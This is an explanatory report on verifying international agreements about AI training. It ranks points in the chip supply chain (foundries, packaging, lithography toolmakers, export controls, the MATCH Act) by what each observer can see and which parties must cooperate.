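# Ranking Points in the AI Compute Supply Chain for Verification: Who Observes Each and Who Must Agree

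## What is being verified, and how an AI chip reaches a training run

Developers train a large AI model by running a program that repeatedly adjusts billions of numerical settings inside the model to improve its outputs. The program runs on AI chips, which are processors designed for training and using AI models, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs. A large training run uses thousands of these chips for weeks or months, and engineers measure its size in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations.

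Some governments and many researchers want to limit the largest training runs, or at least to know when they happen, because the most capable general-purpose models have tended to come from them. Rival states are unlikely to accept such a limit if neither can check on the other. Verification means checking whether a party's claim about its chips or training runs is true. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) adds that verification usually works by detecting violations. Much of the useful evidence lies outside the building where the training happens. Before a chip reaches that building, it passes through a series of firms, most of which count it, test it or invoice for it. Each stage at which a distinct set of firms does a distinct job is a node of the supply chain. A chokepoint is a node with very few suppliers and few substitutes,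 so whoever controls it can observe or stop most of what flows through.

### The path of one chip

Nvidia's *2026 Annual Review* (2026) includes its yearly filing to US regulators, in which Nvidia names its main suppliers. An Nvidia data-centre GPU, for example, takes roughly the following path.

1. Design: Nvidia's engineers work out the circuits and pass the design to a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, because Nvidia owns no chip factories.
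2. Fabrication: the foundry, TSMC or Samsung, prints the circuits onto silicon wafers, which yield the processor dies.
3. Memory: SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and feed it data at high speed.
4. Packaging: a specialised plant joins dies and HBM into one working unit, a step known as advanced packaging, for which Nvidia uses TSMC's CoWoS technology.
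5. Server assembly: contract manufacturers such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet assemble and test the final products.
6. Shipping: Nvidia, a server maker or a distributor sends the machines to the buyer, often across a border, where customs and export rules apply.
7. Data centre: an operator installs the servers and supplies them with power, cooling and fast networking.
8. Use: an AI developer, who either owns the chips or rents them from a cloud provider, starts the training run, usually from somewhere else.

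The chain is less linear than the numbering suggests. Memory and processor dies come from different factories and meet only at packaging, so there are no finished AI chips to count before that step. The factories also differ in how much of their work is for AI. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks how much of each component goes to four designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. Epoch AI found that in 2025 those four took over 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM supply by value, but only about 12% of advanced logic, the category that covers processor dies. An inspector would therefore see mostly AI chips on a CoWoS line but mostly other products in a leading-edge chip factory.

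### Why computation is the handle

Training also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, and a regulator could in principle watch any of these. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues for watching computing power, or "compute", because it can be detected, denied and counted, and its supply is concentrated. Each of these four properties has a limit that matters later for judging particular nodes.

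Large AI data centres are hard to hide. By the figures Sastry and colleagues use, a cluster of 20,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip the field commonly uses as a yardstick, draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. A facility like that needs permits and a power allocation, but an operator could put one underground or inside another industrial site. Someone who finds the building still doesn't know whether the chips in it are training a model, serving users or doing work unrelated to AI.

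Access to a chip can be denied because a chip is a physical object with finite capacity. While one user occupies it another cannot, and whoever holds it can disconnect anyone else. Data and algorithms are harder to deny because nobody can recall a file that others have already copied. In the 1970s, the US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. The power to deny access passes to whoever holds the chip, so a foundry that comes to distrust a customer can refuse the next order but cannot cut off chips already running in that customer's data centre.

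Chips are easier to measure than any other input to AI development. Inspectors can count them, and data sheets give their speed, so a mixed stock of chips can be expressed in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing capacity of one H100. Talent has no comparable unit, and the nearest measures are things like citation counts. However, the number of operations used in training only approximates what the finished model can do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. If that trend continues, a limit on training operations set today would in two years allow models as capable as those that now need nine times the limit.

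The supply chain is worth studying alongside the data centre because a few firms dominate it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes a chain in which TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic and dominates the packaging, three firms make HBM, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits. New suppliers cannot appear quickly, since those machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. This concentration could still change. China already has a domestic supply chain that produces some notable AI chips, as Scher and colleagues concede, and an observer at TSMC or ASML would learn little about its output.

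### From a count of chips to a training run

Four numbers give the size of a training run:

training computation (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed of each chip (FLOP per second) × utilisation × time (seconds)

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. Language-model training typically reaches between 20% and 60%, because the chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. Peak speed depends on the number format. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations per second in FP16, which stores each number in 16 bits, and at about twice that in FP8, which uses 8 bits.

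Suppose someone has 16 H100s, two ordinary servers' worth, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, and wants to train a model with 10^22 FLOP. In FP8 at 50% utilisation the 16 chips perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second. They need some 632,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, which is the figure Scher and colleagues give. They call these settings realistic but optimistic. Less favourable ones stretch the same run to two or three weeks:

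| Number format | Utilisation | 16 H100s reach 10^22 FLOP in | 16 H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP8 | 50% | 7.3 days | 2.0 years |
| FP16 | 50% | 14.6 days | 4.0 years |
| FP16 | 35% | 20.9 days | 5.7 years |

Rules that use such figures apply above a set amount of computation, called a compute threshold. The European Union already has two. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP is a general-purpose model, and that one above 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of meeting the higher threshold. A developer needs about 2,600 H100s to reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, in FP16 at 50% utilisation. The number of chips needed rises in proportion to the threshold, so a verifier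 could be looking for a couple of servers or a large industrial site, depending on the threshold chosen.

Different observers can know different terms of the formula. An observer is a firm, government or inspector that sees a given fact at a node in the supply chain. Packaging plants, server makers and sellers can know how many chips there are and how fast each one is. Utilisation, running time and the nature of the job are facts about the data centre, so a chip count made upstream gives only an upper limit on computation. For example, sixteen H100s running flat out in FP8 for a year cannot exceed about 10^24 FLOP. The count does not show whether the chips spent that year on training or on inference, which is running finished models for users. This is a serious gap because inference already made up the majority of AI computation by 2024, as Sastry and colleagues noted.

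### Three verification jobs

"Verifying compute" covers three jobs, and a node excellent for one may be useless for another. Koopmanschap and Barten distinguish them by a chip's status when the checking begins.

One job is accounting for newly made chips. Observers follow each chip from the factory to a known data centre so that none disappears on the way. This is mostly bookkeeping, and it relies on supply being concentrated, so that observers only have to cover a small number of plants and the shipping routes that leave them.

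Another is finding chips that already exist, since factory monitoring can't account for chips that shipped before it began. Koopmanschap and Barten report an estimated world stock of 20.2 million frontier AI chips, of which researchers could trace 15.7 million to an owning company. Finding where the chips are is harder. A search of public sources, limited to large sites, located facilities housing only 15% of the stock.

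The remaining job is checking what known chips are doing. Inspectors, cameras, power meters, network monitors and security features inside the chips could all contribute. Scher and Thiergart describe one method, compute accounting, which applies the training formula in reverse. The data centre keeps a register of its chips' activity, a verifier tests whether the register is accurate, and the operator then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. This job is the least mature technically. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, find plausible ways to do it but warn that many of the technologies have yet to be built or stress-tested. They also divide the problem differently, between the uses of compute that a party declares and those it conceals. Their division is a useful correction because a concealed run can share a fully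 declared data centre with legitimate work.

If accounting for new chips works from a certain date, no more chips can be hidden after that, and the search for existing ones has to succeed only once. Whether that search is worthwhile is disputed, because new production will soon far exceed the old stock. Scher and colleagues think it is, since the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips and not from their share of the total. The answer seems to depend on how many chips a violation requires. If 16 H100s are enough, a few million untraced chips remain a problem however many newer ones appear, but if it takes a hundred thousand current chips, a hidden stockpile matters less each year as it ages.

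Scher and Thiergart prefer to search by following chips rather than looking for buildings, because the chip supply chain is narrow and covert data centres may be hard to detect. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, so no single building need look suspicious.

### Restriction, export controls and treaties

Restriction is a fourth aim, and people often confuse it with verification. It means refusing or limiting supply, whether or not anyone checks what the buyer does with the goods. To restrict sales of AI chips, a government needs to know how fast a chip is, who is buying it and where it is going, but it doesn't need to know about any training run. ASML could prevent the production of many chips by refusing to sell a lithography machine, but it can't tell what existing chips compute. A ranking of nodes for restriction can therefore differ greatly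 from a ranking for verification, which is why the purpose has to be chosen before the criteria.

Restriction works without the target's consent, but Baker and colleagues point out that country-wide bans on chip exports affect harmless uses as well as the military uses they are meant to stop. They suggest that checks on how exported chips are used could let companies sell more while serving the same security goals.

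Export controls, the main form of restriction, already exist. They require a seller to obtain a government licence before sending listed goods to certain countries or buyers. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them. Nvidia dates the first licence requirements on its A100 and H100 chips to August 2022, and the government extended them to more products and countries in October 2023. The rules define a controlled chip partly by its total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies speed by the bit length of the numbers processed, so an H100 scores about 15,800 in either FP16 or FP8. The rules change often. A rule published in January 2025 would have required licences worldwide, but the government announced its withdrawal in May. In April 2025 the government required licences for the H20, a slower chip, and Nvidia took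 a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments. In February 2026 Nvidia received a licence to ship small amounts of a faster chip, the H200, to specific customers in China, on condition that the chips first pass through an inspection in the United States. Such an inspection can establish what is being shipped, but not what the chips will later compute. Nvidia warns its investors that licences may also carry conditions on use, and those conditions would need verification as well.

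Treaty verification exists for nuclear, chemical and missile agreements, but it is only proposed for AI. States in such a treaty accept limits and let others check their compliance. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors nuclear facilities with over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could monitor the gates of designated factories for thirteen years, weighing and sometimes x-raying the larger vehicles that came out. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for bringing similar methods to AI, including a full draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, but no state has adopted any of them. The missile precedent applies only partly to AI, because a scale at the gate helps to find something as big as a missile, but the outside of a chip shows little about what it can do. AI inspectors would probably have to enter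 the factories and data centres, with the agreement of the firms that run them and the host governments.

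## How to map the supply chain and choose the criteria for ranking it

Anyone who wants to rank the nodes has to map them first, and the map depends on what the verifier wants to know. The work has five steps:

1. Fix the claim to be checked.
2. List the nodes that bear on it.
3. Name the firms at each node and the states with authority over them.
4. Record what each observer there sees and does not see.
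5. Name the required parties, meaning the firms and governments without whose cooperation a measure at that node cannot work.

A usable claim names a quantity, a place and a period. Delivery records cannot test a claim as broad as "State X is not training dangerous models", but they can test whether every AI chip packaged after 1 January and sold to a buyer in State X is now in a data centre that State X has declared. Nuclear inspectors work from a similarly specific claim. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153, 1972), the template for inspections in states without nuclear weapons, sets the objective as the timely detection of the diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material. Someone therefore has to decide how much material is significant and how soon inspectors must detect that it is missing. A claim about chips needs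 the same two figures, for example detecting the diversion of 1,000 chips within 90 days.

The list should start a new node wherever goods change hands, change form or cross a border, because somebody usually makes a record there. It also needs a starting point. INFCIRC/153, the model agreement for nuclear safeguards, exempts mining and ore processing. After that, states report only imports and exports until the uranium is pure enough for enrichment or for making fuel, when full accounting begins. A verifier of chips could likewise ask for simple reports on the early stages and start counting once there is an identifiable AI chip.

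The map should show where each firm has its plants and headquarters and which state's export rules cover its technology, since these can be three different states. The sources for this step have gaps. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, used a language model to extract relationships between organisations from over 13,000 public documents. When they checked 50 relationships by hand, they fully confirmed 45, found one error and could not check the sources for the other four. The individual links therefore look fairly reliable, but coverage is uneven because the searches were in English, started from 36 large model providers and could not reach private contracts.

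Factory databases have similar problems. The OECD's *The chip landscape* notes that Samsung's website listed eleven generations of its process for making logic chips, while one commercial database had five and another had eight, and the lists only partly overlapped. The OECD also thinks that China's real capacity is probably higher than its own estimate, because Chinese manufacturers have little incentive to publish theirs. This gap is a problem if China is one of the states whose claims need checking.

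In the fourth step, it helps to separate what an observer sees directly from what it learns from other people's records. For example, a server maker can count the chips on its own assembly line, but if it copies a delivery address from an order form, it is relying on the buyer's claim about where the machines will go.

The required parties depend on the measure, so they can differ between two measures at the same node. In Koopmanschap and Barten's example of searching for hidden data centres, a state can use satellites without asking anyone, but it needs access to the other state's airspace to fly surveillance aircraft and the power company's help to check electricity records.

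### Watching and denying

In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), Farrell and Newman distinguish between watching a flow and stopping it in international networks where a few hubs carry most of the traffic. A government with physical access to a hub, or legal authority over it, can collect the information that passes through. They call this the panopticon effect, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which a few guards could observe everyone. The government may also be able to limit or penalise other parties' use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect.

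Their first case study is SWIFT, a cooperative with headquarters near Brussels that carries payment messages between some 11,000 financial institutions. The United States and its allies together have enough authority over SWIFT to obtain information and to cut countries off, as long as they agree. The second is the internet, where the US government can oblige American companies to hand over data without its allies' consent, but cannot cut another state off because no domestic institution has the power to order that. Control of a hub therefore depends on having jurisdiction and institutions that can give the particular order. Where several states share the hubs, they may also need to coordinate.

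Two imaginary companies show how this applies to chips. One is the only maker of a chemical that every chip factory needs. It could halt production everywhere, but its order book contains nothing about AI. The other is a small distributor that delivers 5% of the world's AI servers. It could stop very little, since its customers would buy elsewhere, but it knows the model, number and delivery address of all the servers it handles. A government would choose the chemical maker if it wanted to restrict supply, but would learn more from the distributor if it wanted to verify where chips went.

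Denying access can also make watching harder, because customers who fear a refusal look for other suppliers. Farrell and Newman recount that Germany developed wireless in response to Britain's control of undersea telegraph cables. SWIFT began partly because banks did not want to depend on a system owned by one New York competitor. Something similar may be happening with AI chips. The OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* cites a 2025 estimate that Huawei had 28% of the Chinese market for AI chips, against Nvidia's 54%, and suggests that restrictions on Nvidia may split the Chinese market from the others. An observer who relies on Nvidia's sales records would then see less of China's computing capacity each year.

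This theory is about power over other states. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner, 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor can exploit its position in a network for a bargaining advantage. A state that reads its rival's payment traffic doesn't need the rival to believe what it finds. In a treaty, though, the accused side and third parties have to accept the evidence, so information from a hub that only one side controls is more useful as a lead than as proof. Nuclear inspectors already treat national intelligence this way. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes how intelligence agencies voluntarily give inspectors tips about suspect sites, which the inspectors then investigate themselves.

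### Six criteria

Supplier concentration is the easiest criterion to quantify. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares. For three suppliers with 50%, 30% and 20% of a market, the HHI is 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38. Its reciprocal, about 2.6, is the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score. When concentration is high, inspectors have fewer plants to cover and fewer managers to persuade. But each supplier has more power to refuse, and there may be no second supplier whose figures inspectors could use to detect a false report.

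The index should measure one node at a time. Cen and colleagues calculated an HHI of 0.054 for AI compute and hardware, equivalent to about 18 equal firms. But according to the OECD, TSMC's leadership said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators are made with its technologies. Both figures can be right, because Cen and colleagues counted documented relationships among 740 companies at many stages of the chain and did not weight them by sales.

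The AI-related share of the flow determines how much irrelevant business an inspector has to look through. A high share makes inspection cheaper and exposes fewer secrets of firms that have nothing to do with AI. INFCIRC/153 follows the same principle when it concentrates checks on the stages that handle material from which weapons could readily be made. The share depends on the unit of measurement, though. AI chips are large and expensive, so a factory's AI share will be higher by value than by number of chips. A high share also doesn't imply high coverage. Suppose two plants make all the world's AI chips. One devotes 90% of its output to them but makes only a fifth of the supply, while the other devotes 15% and makes the rest. The first plant is easier to inspect, but inspecting it alone would miss four-fifths of the supply.

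What the operator can observe matters most for verification and is the hardest criterion to score. One method is to list the facts the claim depends on, such as the number of chips, their speed, their serial numbers, the next holder, the final location, the hours of use and the type of job. The assessor then marks each fact as observed directly, known only from other people's records, or unknown. Adding up the marks would treat all facts as equally important, so the weights must depend on the claim. For example, hours of use are essential to a claim about training runs but irrelevant to one about where chips are. The score doesn't measure whether the operator would share its information, or whether an outsider could detect a lie.

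To count the required parties, the assessor can go through the firms and governments one at a time and ask whether the measure would still work if that one refused. Fewer is usually better. If each party agrees with a probability of 90%, independently of the others, then three parties all agree 73% of the time and eight only 43%. In practice, allies tend to move together, so one hostile government can matter more than five friendly ones, and the criterion should therefore include alignment as well as the number of parties. Past behaviour, such as which export controls a government has already adopted, gives some indication of alignment, as does the revenue a firm would lose. Koopmanschap and Barten leave these frictions out of their technical analysis but warn that they may limit verification before the technical constraints do. An extra party can also be an advantage, because a rival state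 has more reason to trust a count if its own inspectors took part.

Before a measure takes effect, governments need time to pass laws, hire inspectors and install equipment, and then the monitored goods need time to make up a useful part of the world's stock. If the world starts with 20 million unmonitored chips, adds 10 million monitored ones a year and retires no old chips, the measure covers a third of all chips after one year and half after two. Faster growth in production shortens the wait. The wait is also shorter when chips are counted in H100-equivalents, because newer chips are faster. The ranking should give weight to how soon a measure takes effect, because the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling. But this criterion favours the data-centre end of the chain, where a measure can apply to chips already in use, and it can undervalue a slower measure that would be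 harder to evade later.

Ease of substitution is how quickly and cheaply buyers could do the same job without the node. A node that is hard to replace stays useful after firms and states have adapted to the monitoring. The best measure would be the time and money a customer needs to qualify another supplier, along with any loss of performance, but published data rarely include all of this. The OECD notes that two factories with the same 40-nanometre process may not be substitutes, because one could be set up for power-management chips and the other for radio chips. Switching is even harder when a design depends on one foundry's method for both fabrication and packaging. Commercial estimates also assume a buyer who cares about cost, whereas a government that wants to evade an agreement may accept slower and more expensive chips. A sole supplier is usually hard to replace, so a ranking that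 scores concentration and substitution separately partly counts the same fact twice.

### Borrowing from nuclear safeguards

INFCIRC/153 contains an accounting vocabulary that carries over to chips fairly well:

| Nuclear term | Meaning in INFCIRC/153 | Chip counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic point | A location that, combined with all the other strategic points, yields the information that safeguards need | A node in a set that together covers the claim |
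| Key measurement point | A place where material appears in a form that allows measurement | A test station or loading dock where staff scan serial numbers |
| Material balance area | An area where the quantity in every transfer, and the stock inside, can be determined | A plant, warehouse or data centre |
| Material unaccounted for | Book inventory minus physical inventory | Chips in the records that a count fails to find |
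| Shipper/receiver difference | The sender's stated quantity minus the recipient's measured quantity | Chips that left one node and did not reach the next |
| Effective kilogram | Weight adjusted for the type of material and its enrichment | The H100-equivalent |

The definition of a strategic point is the most useful of these for a ranking, because it describes a set of places. Nodes should be judged together, since two with excellent individual scores may supply the same information and two mediocre ones may complement each other. Inspection effort can also be uneven across such a set. INFCIRC/153 allows at most 50 person-days of routine inspection a year for a reactor above a minimum size, but the limit is at least 450 for a comparable processing plant that handles plutonium or sufficiently enriched uranium.

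For two adjacent nodes, A upstream and B downstream, a chip balance over a fixed period looks like this:

chips unaccounted for = (in transit at the start + shipped by A to B) − (received by B + proven scrapped or destroyed on the way + in transit at the end)

Suppose 4,000 chips are in transit from A to B when a quarter begins, and A ships another 100,000. B receives 97,500, the carrier documents the destruction of 500, and 5,400 are still in transit at the end. That leaves 104,000 − 103,400 = 600 chips unaccounted for. If they are H100s working in FP16 at 50% utilisation, they can perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days. Koopmanschap and Barten list four proposed agreements, with outright bans starting at thresholds from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, so a 90-day run on the missing chips would break only the strictest ban. Five such quarters would leave 3,000 chips unaccounted for, enough to reach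 10^25 FLOP in 90 days.

Losses are easy to hide in the in-transit entry because goods on the move are hard to count. INFCIRC/153 addresses this by having states give notice of sizeable exports, normally at least two weeks before the goods are prepared for shipping. The notice gives approximate dispatch and arrival dates and the point at which the recipient becomes responsible. Inspectors may then seal the shipment but may not delay it. With similar notices for chips, a consignment still listed as "in transit" months after its expected arrival would stand out.

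Chips can also disappear inside a node, so each node needs its own account. Its opening stock plus receipts should equal its shipments, documented scrap and the closing stock that inspectors count. This is harder to check where the goods change form. For example, a plant that puts two dies in each chip can make 100,000 chips from 200,000 dies. If the operator reports that 5% of the chips fail, it should ship 95,000. If only 3% actually fail, it has 2,000 working chips that appear in no record. Inspectors therefore need to see the scrap, or at least the test results.

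If the sender and recipient agree on a false number, neither one's account will reveal it. For this reason, INFCIRC/153 calls for inspectors to take independent measurements, and it bases the intensity of inspections partly on how independent the operators are from the state's accounting system.

Chips are in some respects easier to track than nuclear material. Much nuclear material is powder or liquid, which inspectors can measure only within limits of accuracy. Finished chips are separate objects that can carry serial numbers, so in principle none should be unaccounted for. Baker adds that the supply of high-end chips is far more concentrated than that of uranium and the equipment for processing it.

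The nuclear analogy fails in other respects. Enriching uranium to weapons grade scatters distinctive particles that inspectors can detect from some distance, and Baker finds no obvious equivalent for AI. Nuclear arms control has also never had to verify what information technology is used for. A chip doesn't change physically when it switches from a permitted job to a forbidden one, and someone in another country can rent it without moving it. A chip balance would not show either the switch or the rental. The significant quantity also shrinks as algorithms improve.

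Accounting can miss what nobody declares, as nuclear inspectors learned. Baker reports that the original safeguards system concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to a nuclear weapon despite inspections, and governments then greatly strengthened the system. Baker knows of no major failure in the strongest version. The existing stock of AI chips poses the same problem. Of the 4.5 million frontier AI chips that researchers had not traced to a particular company, Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. They expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million untraced. That figure comes from public estimates rather than counts at two nodes, so it could include estimation errors as well as hidden chips.

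### Common mapping errors

A common error is to confuse a company's market share with what it can observe. Prominence in a network can mislead in the same way. Cen and colleagues found that TSMC ranked first when companies were scored by how far upstream they sit as suppliers, but Google ranked first by number of relationships, and TSMC was not in the top 15. Both rankings describe a company's position, not what it knows about a training run. Filling in what each observer sees before looking up market shares is a simple way to avoid this confusion.

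Another error is to count firms but not jurisdictions. If three suppliers are equal in size and two are under the authority of one government, the HHI by firm is 0.33, equivalent to three equal suppliers, but the HHI by government is 0.56, equivalent to fewer than two. Counting only firms can also understate how many parties must agree, because a single company with plants in three countries may need three governments to admit inspectors. A map that lists only company names would then show one required party instead of at least four.

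Suppliers can also look independent when they share an input. Nvidia, AMD and the cloud companies that design their own chips are competitors, but nearly all of them depend on TSMC. The competing foundries that make AI chips all depend on ASML. According to the OECD, ASML buys optical parts from a Carl Zeiss subsidiary in which it owns 24.9%. Shared inputs like these matter for restriction because they make the chain more concentrated than the number of suppliers suggests. In verification, the shared input that causes problems is often a record. If a server maker's count and a customs declaration both rely on the chip designer's list of serial numbers, both checks can miss a chip that isn't on the list.

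## Assessing lithography tools, design software and materials

Chip designers and foundries depend on suppliers of machines, design software and raw materials. These suppliers never handle finished AI chips, so they cannot count them, but some can eventually stop a factory by refusing to supply it. Suppliers differ widely in how long this takes and in which governments can order a refusal.

### What extreme-ultraviolet lithography does

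A lithography machine prints a chip's circuit pattern. It shines light through or off a patterned plate, called a mask, and projects a shrunken image onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. ASML's *Annual Report 2025* explains what limits the fineness of the pattern with the Rayleigh criterion:

smallest printable feature = k1 × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture describes how well the optics gather and focus light, and k1 covers other improvements to the process. The best older machines use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light and immersion, which means holding a film of water between the lens and the wafer to raise the aperture to 1.35. Their light has a wavelength of 193 nanometres, according to ASML's *Light and lasers*, compared with 13.5 for extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light. EUV machines have an aperture of 0.33, or 0.55 in the newest models. If k1 is 0.3, the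 smallest features are about 43 nanometres for DUV immersion, 12 for EUV at the 0.33 aperture and 7 for EUV at 0.55.

EUV light is hard to make. In ASML's machines, a generator shoots tiny drops of molten tin at 70 metres per second. Some 50,000 times a second, one laser pulse flattens a drop and a stronger one vaporises it into a plasma that gives off the light.

A chipmaker without EUV can still print fine circuits by splitting one layer's pattern over several DUV exposures. This takes more masks and steps, and fewer of the chips work. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* describes the Chinese foundry SMIC doing this on its 7-nanometre lines, with immersion machines from ASML and Japan's Nikon. Refusing to sell EUV machines therefore makes advanced chips scarcer and more expensive, but doesn't prevent their production.

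### Why ASML is alone, and whom it depends on

ASML began studying EUV in 1997 and introduced its main line of EUV machines in 2013. *ASML Holding*, an encyclopaedia article, says that in 1999 the company joined a consortium with Intel and two other US chipmakers to use US Department of Energy research. Because the research was publicly funded, licensing it required US approval. In 2000 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, an American toolmaker that also had access to the results. Nikon and Canon, the Japanese makers of older lithography machines, never brought an EUV machine to market.

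A new competitor would need suppliers as well as know-how. *What EUV lithography is*, by the German company TRUMPF, describes a 180-tonne machine with more than 100,000 parts. TRUMPF supplies the laser and Zeiss, also German, supplies the optics. Zeiss is probably the hardest supplier to replace. ASML has warned, in a statement quoted by longform.social, that it would be "materially unable to conduct its business" if Zeiss could not maintain or expand production. Germany could therefore stop EUV production too, although the negotiations over ASML have mostly involved the Netherlands and the United States.

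### What a toolmaker can observe

ASML sold 535 machines of all types in 2025, few enough to list individually. The company knows the buyer and delivery site of each machine, and it often has contact with the machine after delivery because chipmakers rely on it for maintenance. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron station full-time staff at chip factories to calibrate machines and swap parts. These staff can see whether a machine is still there and running. Orders for parts also give a rough idea of use, since a DUV machine that wears out its laser quickly is probably busy.

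ASML is less able to track older equipment. About 95% of the systems it has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, and many customers resell machines they no longer need. ASML refurbishes some of these, but it could lose track of a buyer who uses independent engineers and unauthorised parts. A register built on ASML's sales would also omit machines from Chinese toolmakers.

Even a complete service record would not show which chips the factory makes, or for whom. ASML's current standard EUV machine can expose 220 wafers an hour, or 475,200 over 90 days without a break. If each wafer needs 20 EUV exposures and holds 60 large AI processor dies, the machine could contribute to at most about 1.4 million dies, before any losses to defects. The same record would fit a factory that made only phone processors. Fab inspectors would have to examine the masks or the foundry's orders to tell the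 two apart.

Toolmakers' records can therefore help verify claims about where advanced chips can be made, but not claims about training runs. If State X claimed to have no EUV machines outside its declared factories, ASML could compare its sales and service records with the declared list. It would need permission from the Dutch government, and perhaps its customers, to share the result. Inspecting the machines in person would require the host government's consent. If the claim also covered DUV immersion machines, Nikon and the Japanese government would have to take part too.

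### How the Netherlands and Japan came to control exports

The US government first obtained Dutch cooperation by persuasion. During President Trump's first term, a Chinese customer had ordered an EUV machine that contained too little American technology for US rules to apply. *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece by amuse on X that opposes new legislation, recounts that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the matter with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and that US officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment. The Dutch let the export licence lapse, and ASML never shipped the machine.

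In October 2022 the United States restricted US toolmakers' sales to advanced Chinese chip factories, then asked Japan and the Netherlands to adopt similar controls. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment that July, and the Netherlands began requiring them for its more advanced immersion lithography machines in September.

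The US government also applied its own rules to two older ASML immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i. In September 2024, after the Dutch had updated their controls, the Dutch government took over licensing of both models from the US. The Netherlands added certain measuring and inspection tools to its controls in January 2025, and in November the European Union extended some of the Dutch licence requirements to all its members. Allied controls have thus grown through both persuasion and pressure, with delays at each step.

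The main remaining gap is servicing. American toolmakers are not allowed to maintain equipment in China's advanced factories, but ChinaTalk reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron still maintain theirs, including models they can no longer sell there.

### The MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, is a bill to close such gaps. The House committee's version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), tells US agencies to identify "key chokepoint" equipment, partly by asking whether China or another country of concern makes anything comparable in high volume. Allied countries that make such equipment would have to do three things:

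- control its export to the whole of each country of concern;
- presume that they will refuse licences for any covered goods going to listed chip factories;
- require a licence for servicing equipment in those factories.

If an ally has not done this within 240 days of enactment, the Commerce Department must impose US controls on that ally's exports. The department may extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days. The text covers any foreign product that contains any controlled American content or is made with certain American technology, so a machine like the one Pompeo had to negotiate over would now fall under US rules. The controls can end for an ally that adopts equivalent ones, but Washington must reimpose them if the ally later weakens its own.

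The Senate's version allows 150 days plus up to 90 more. If the president signed the bill on 20 December 2026, the House deadline would fall on 17 August 2027, or 16 October with the extension. The Senate deadline would fall on 19 May, or 17 August with the extension. The House text expires after five years, although ChinaTalk suggests that the bill would make the controls almost impossible to change.

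The bill is close to passing. Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* on 4 December 2026 that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, but had not yet voted on the final package. Negotiators had also softened the servicing provision, so foreign companies would need US permission to service restricted machines but would not be banned outright from doing so.

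The Dutch government opposes the bill, arguing that it goes too far and would hurt European industry (Stan, 2026, *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*). Foreign Minister Tom Berendsen said in Beijing on 25 November that the Dutch aim was to make sure it "will not be passed" (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*). *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (The Hague Insider, 2026) reports that the European Commission and major EU countries support the Dutch. Prime Minister Rob Jetten plans to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

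ASML has a commercial reason to object to the restrictions, since it expects China to provide about 20% of its sales in 2026, down from 29.1% in 2025. Its chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, argues that the restrictions would speed up China's development of competing machines. Supporters reply that allied firms are profiting from work that American firms have had to give up.

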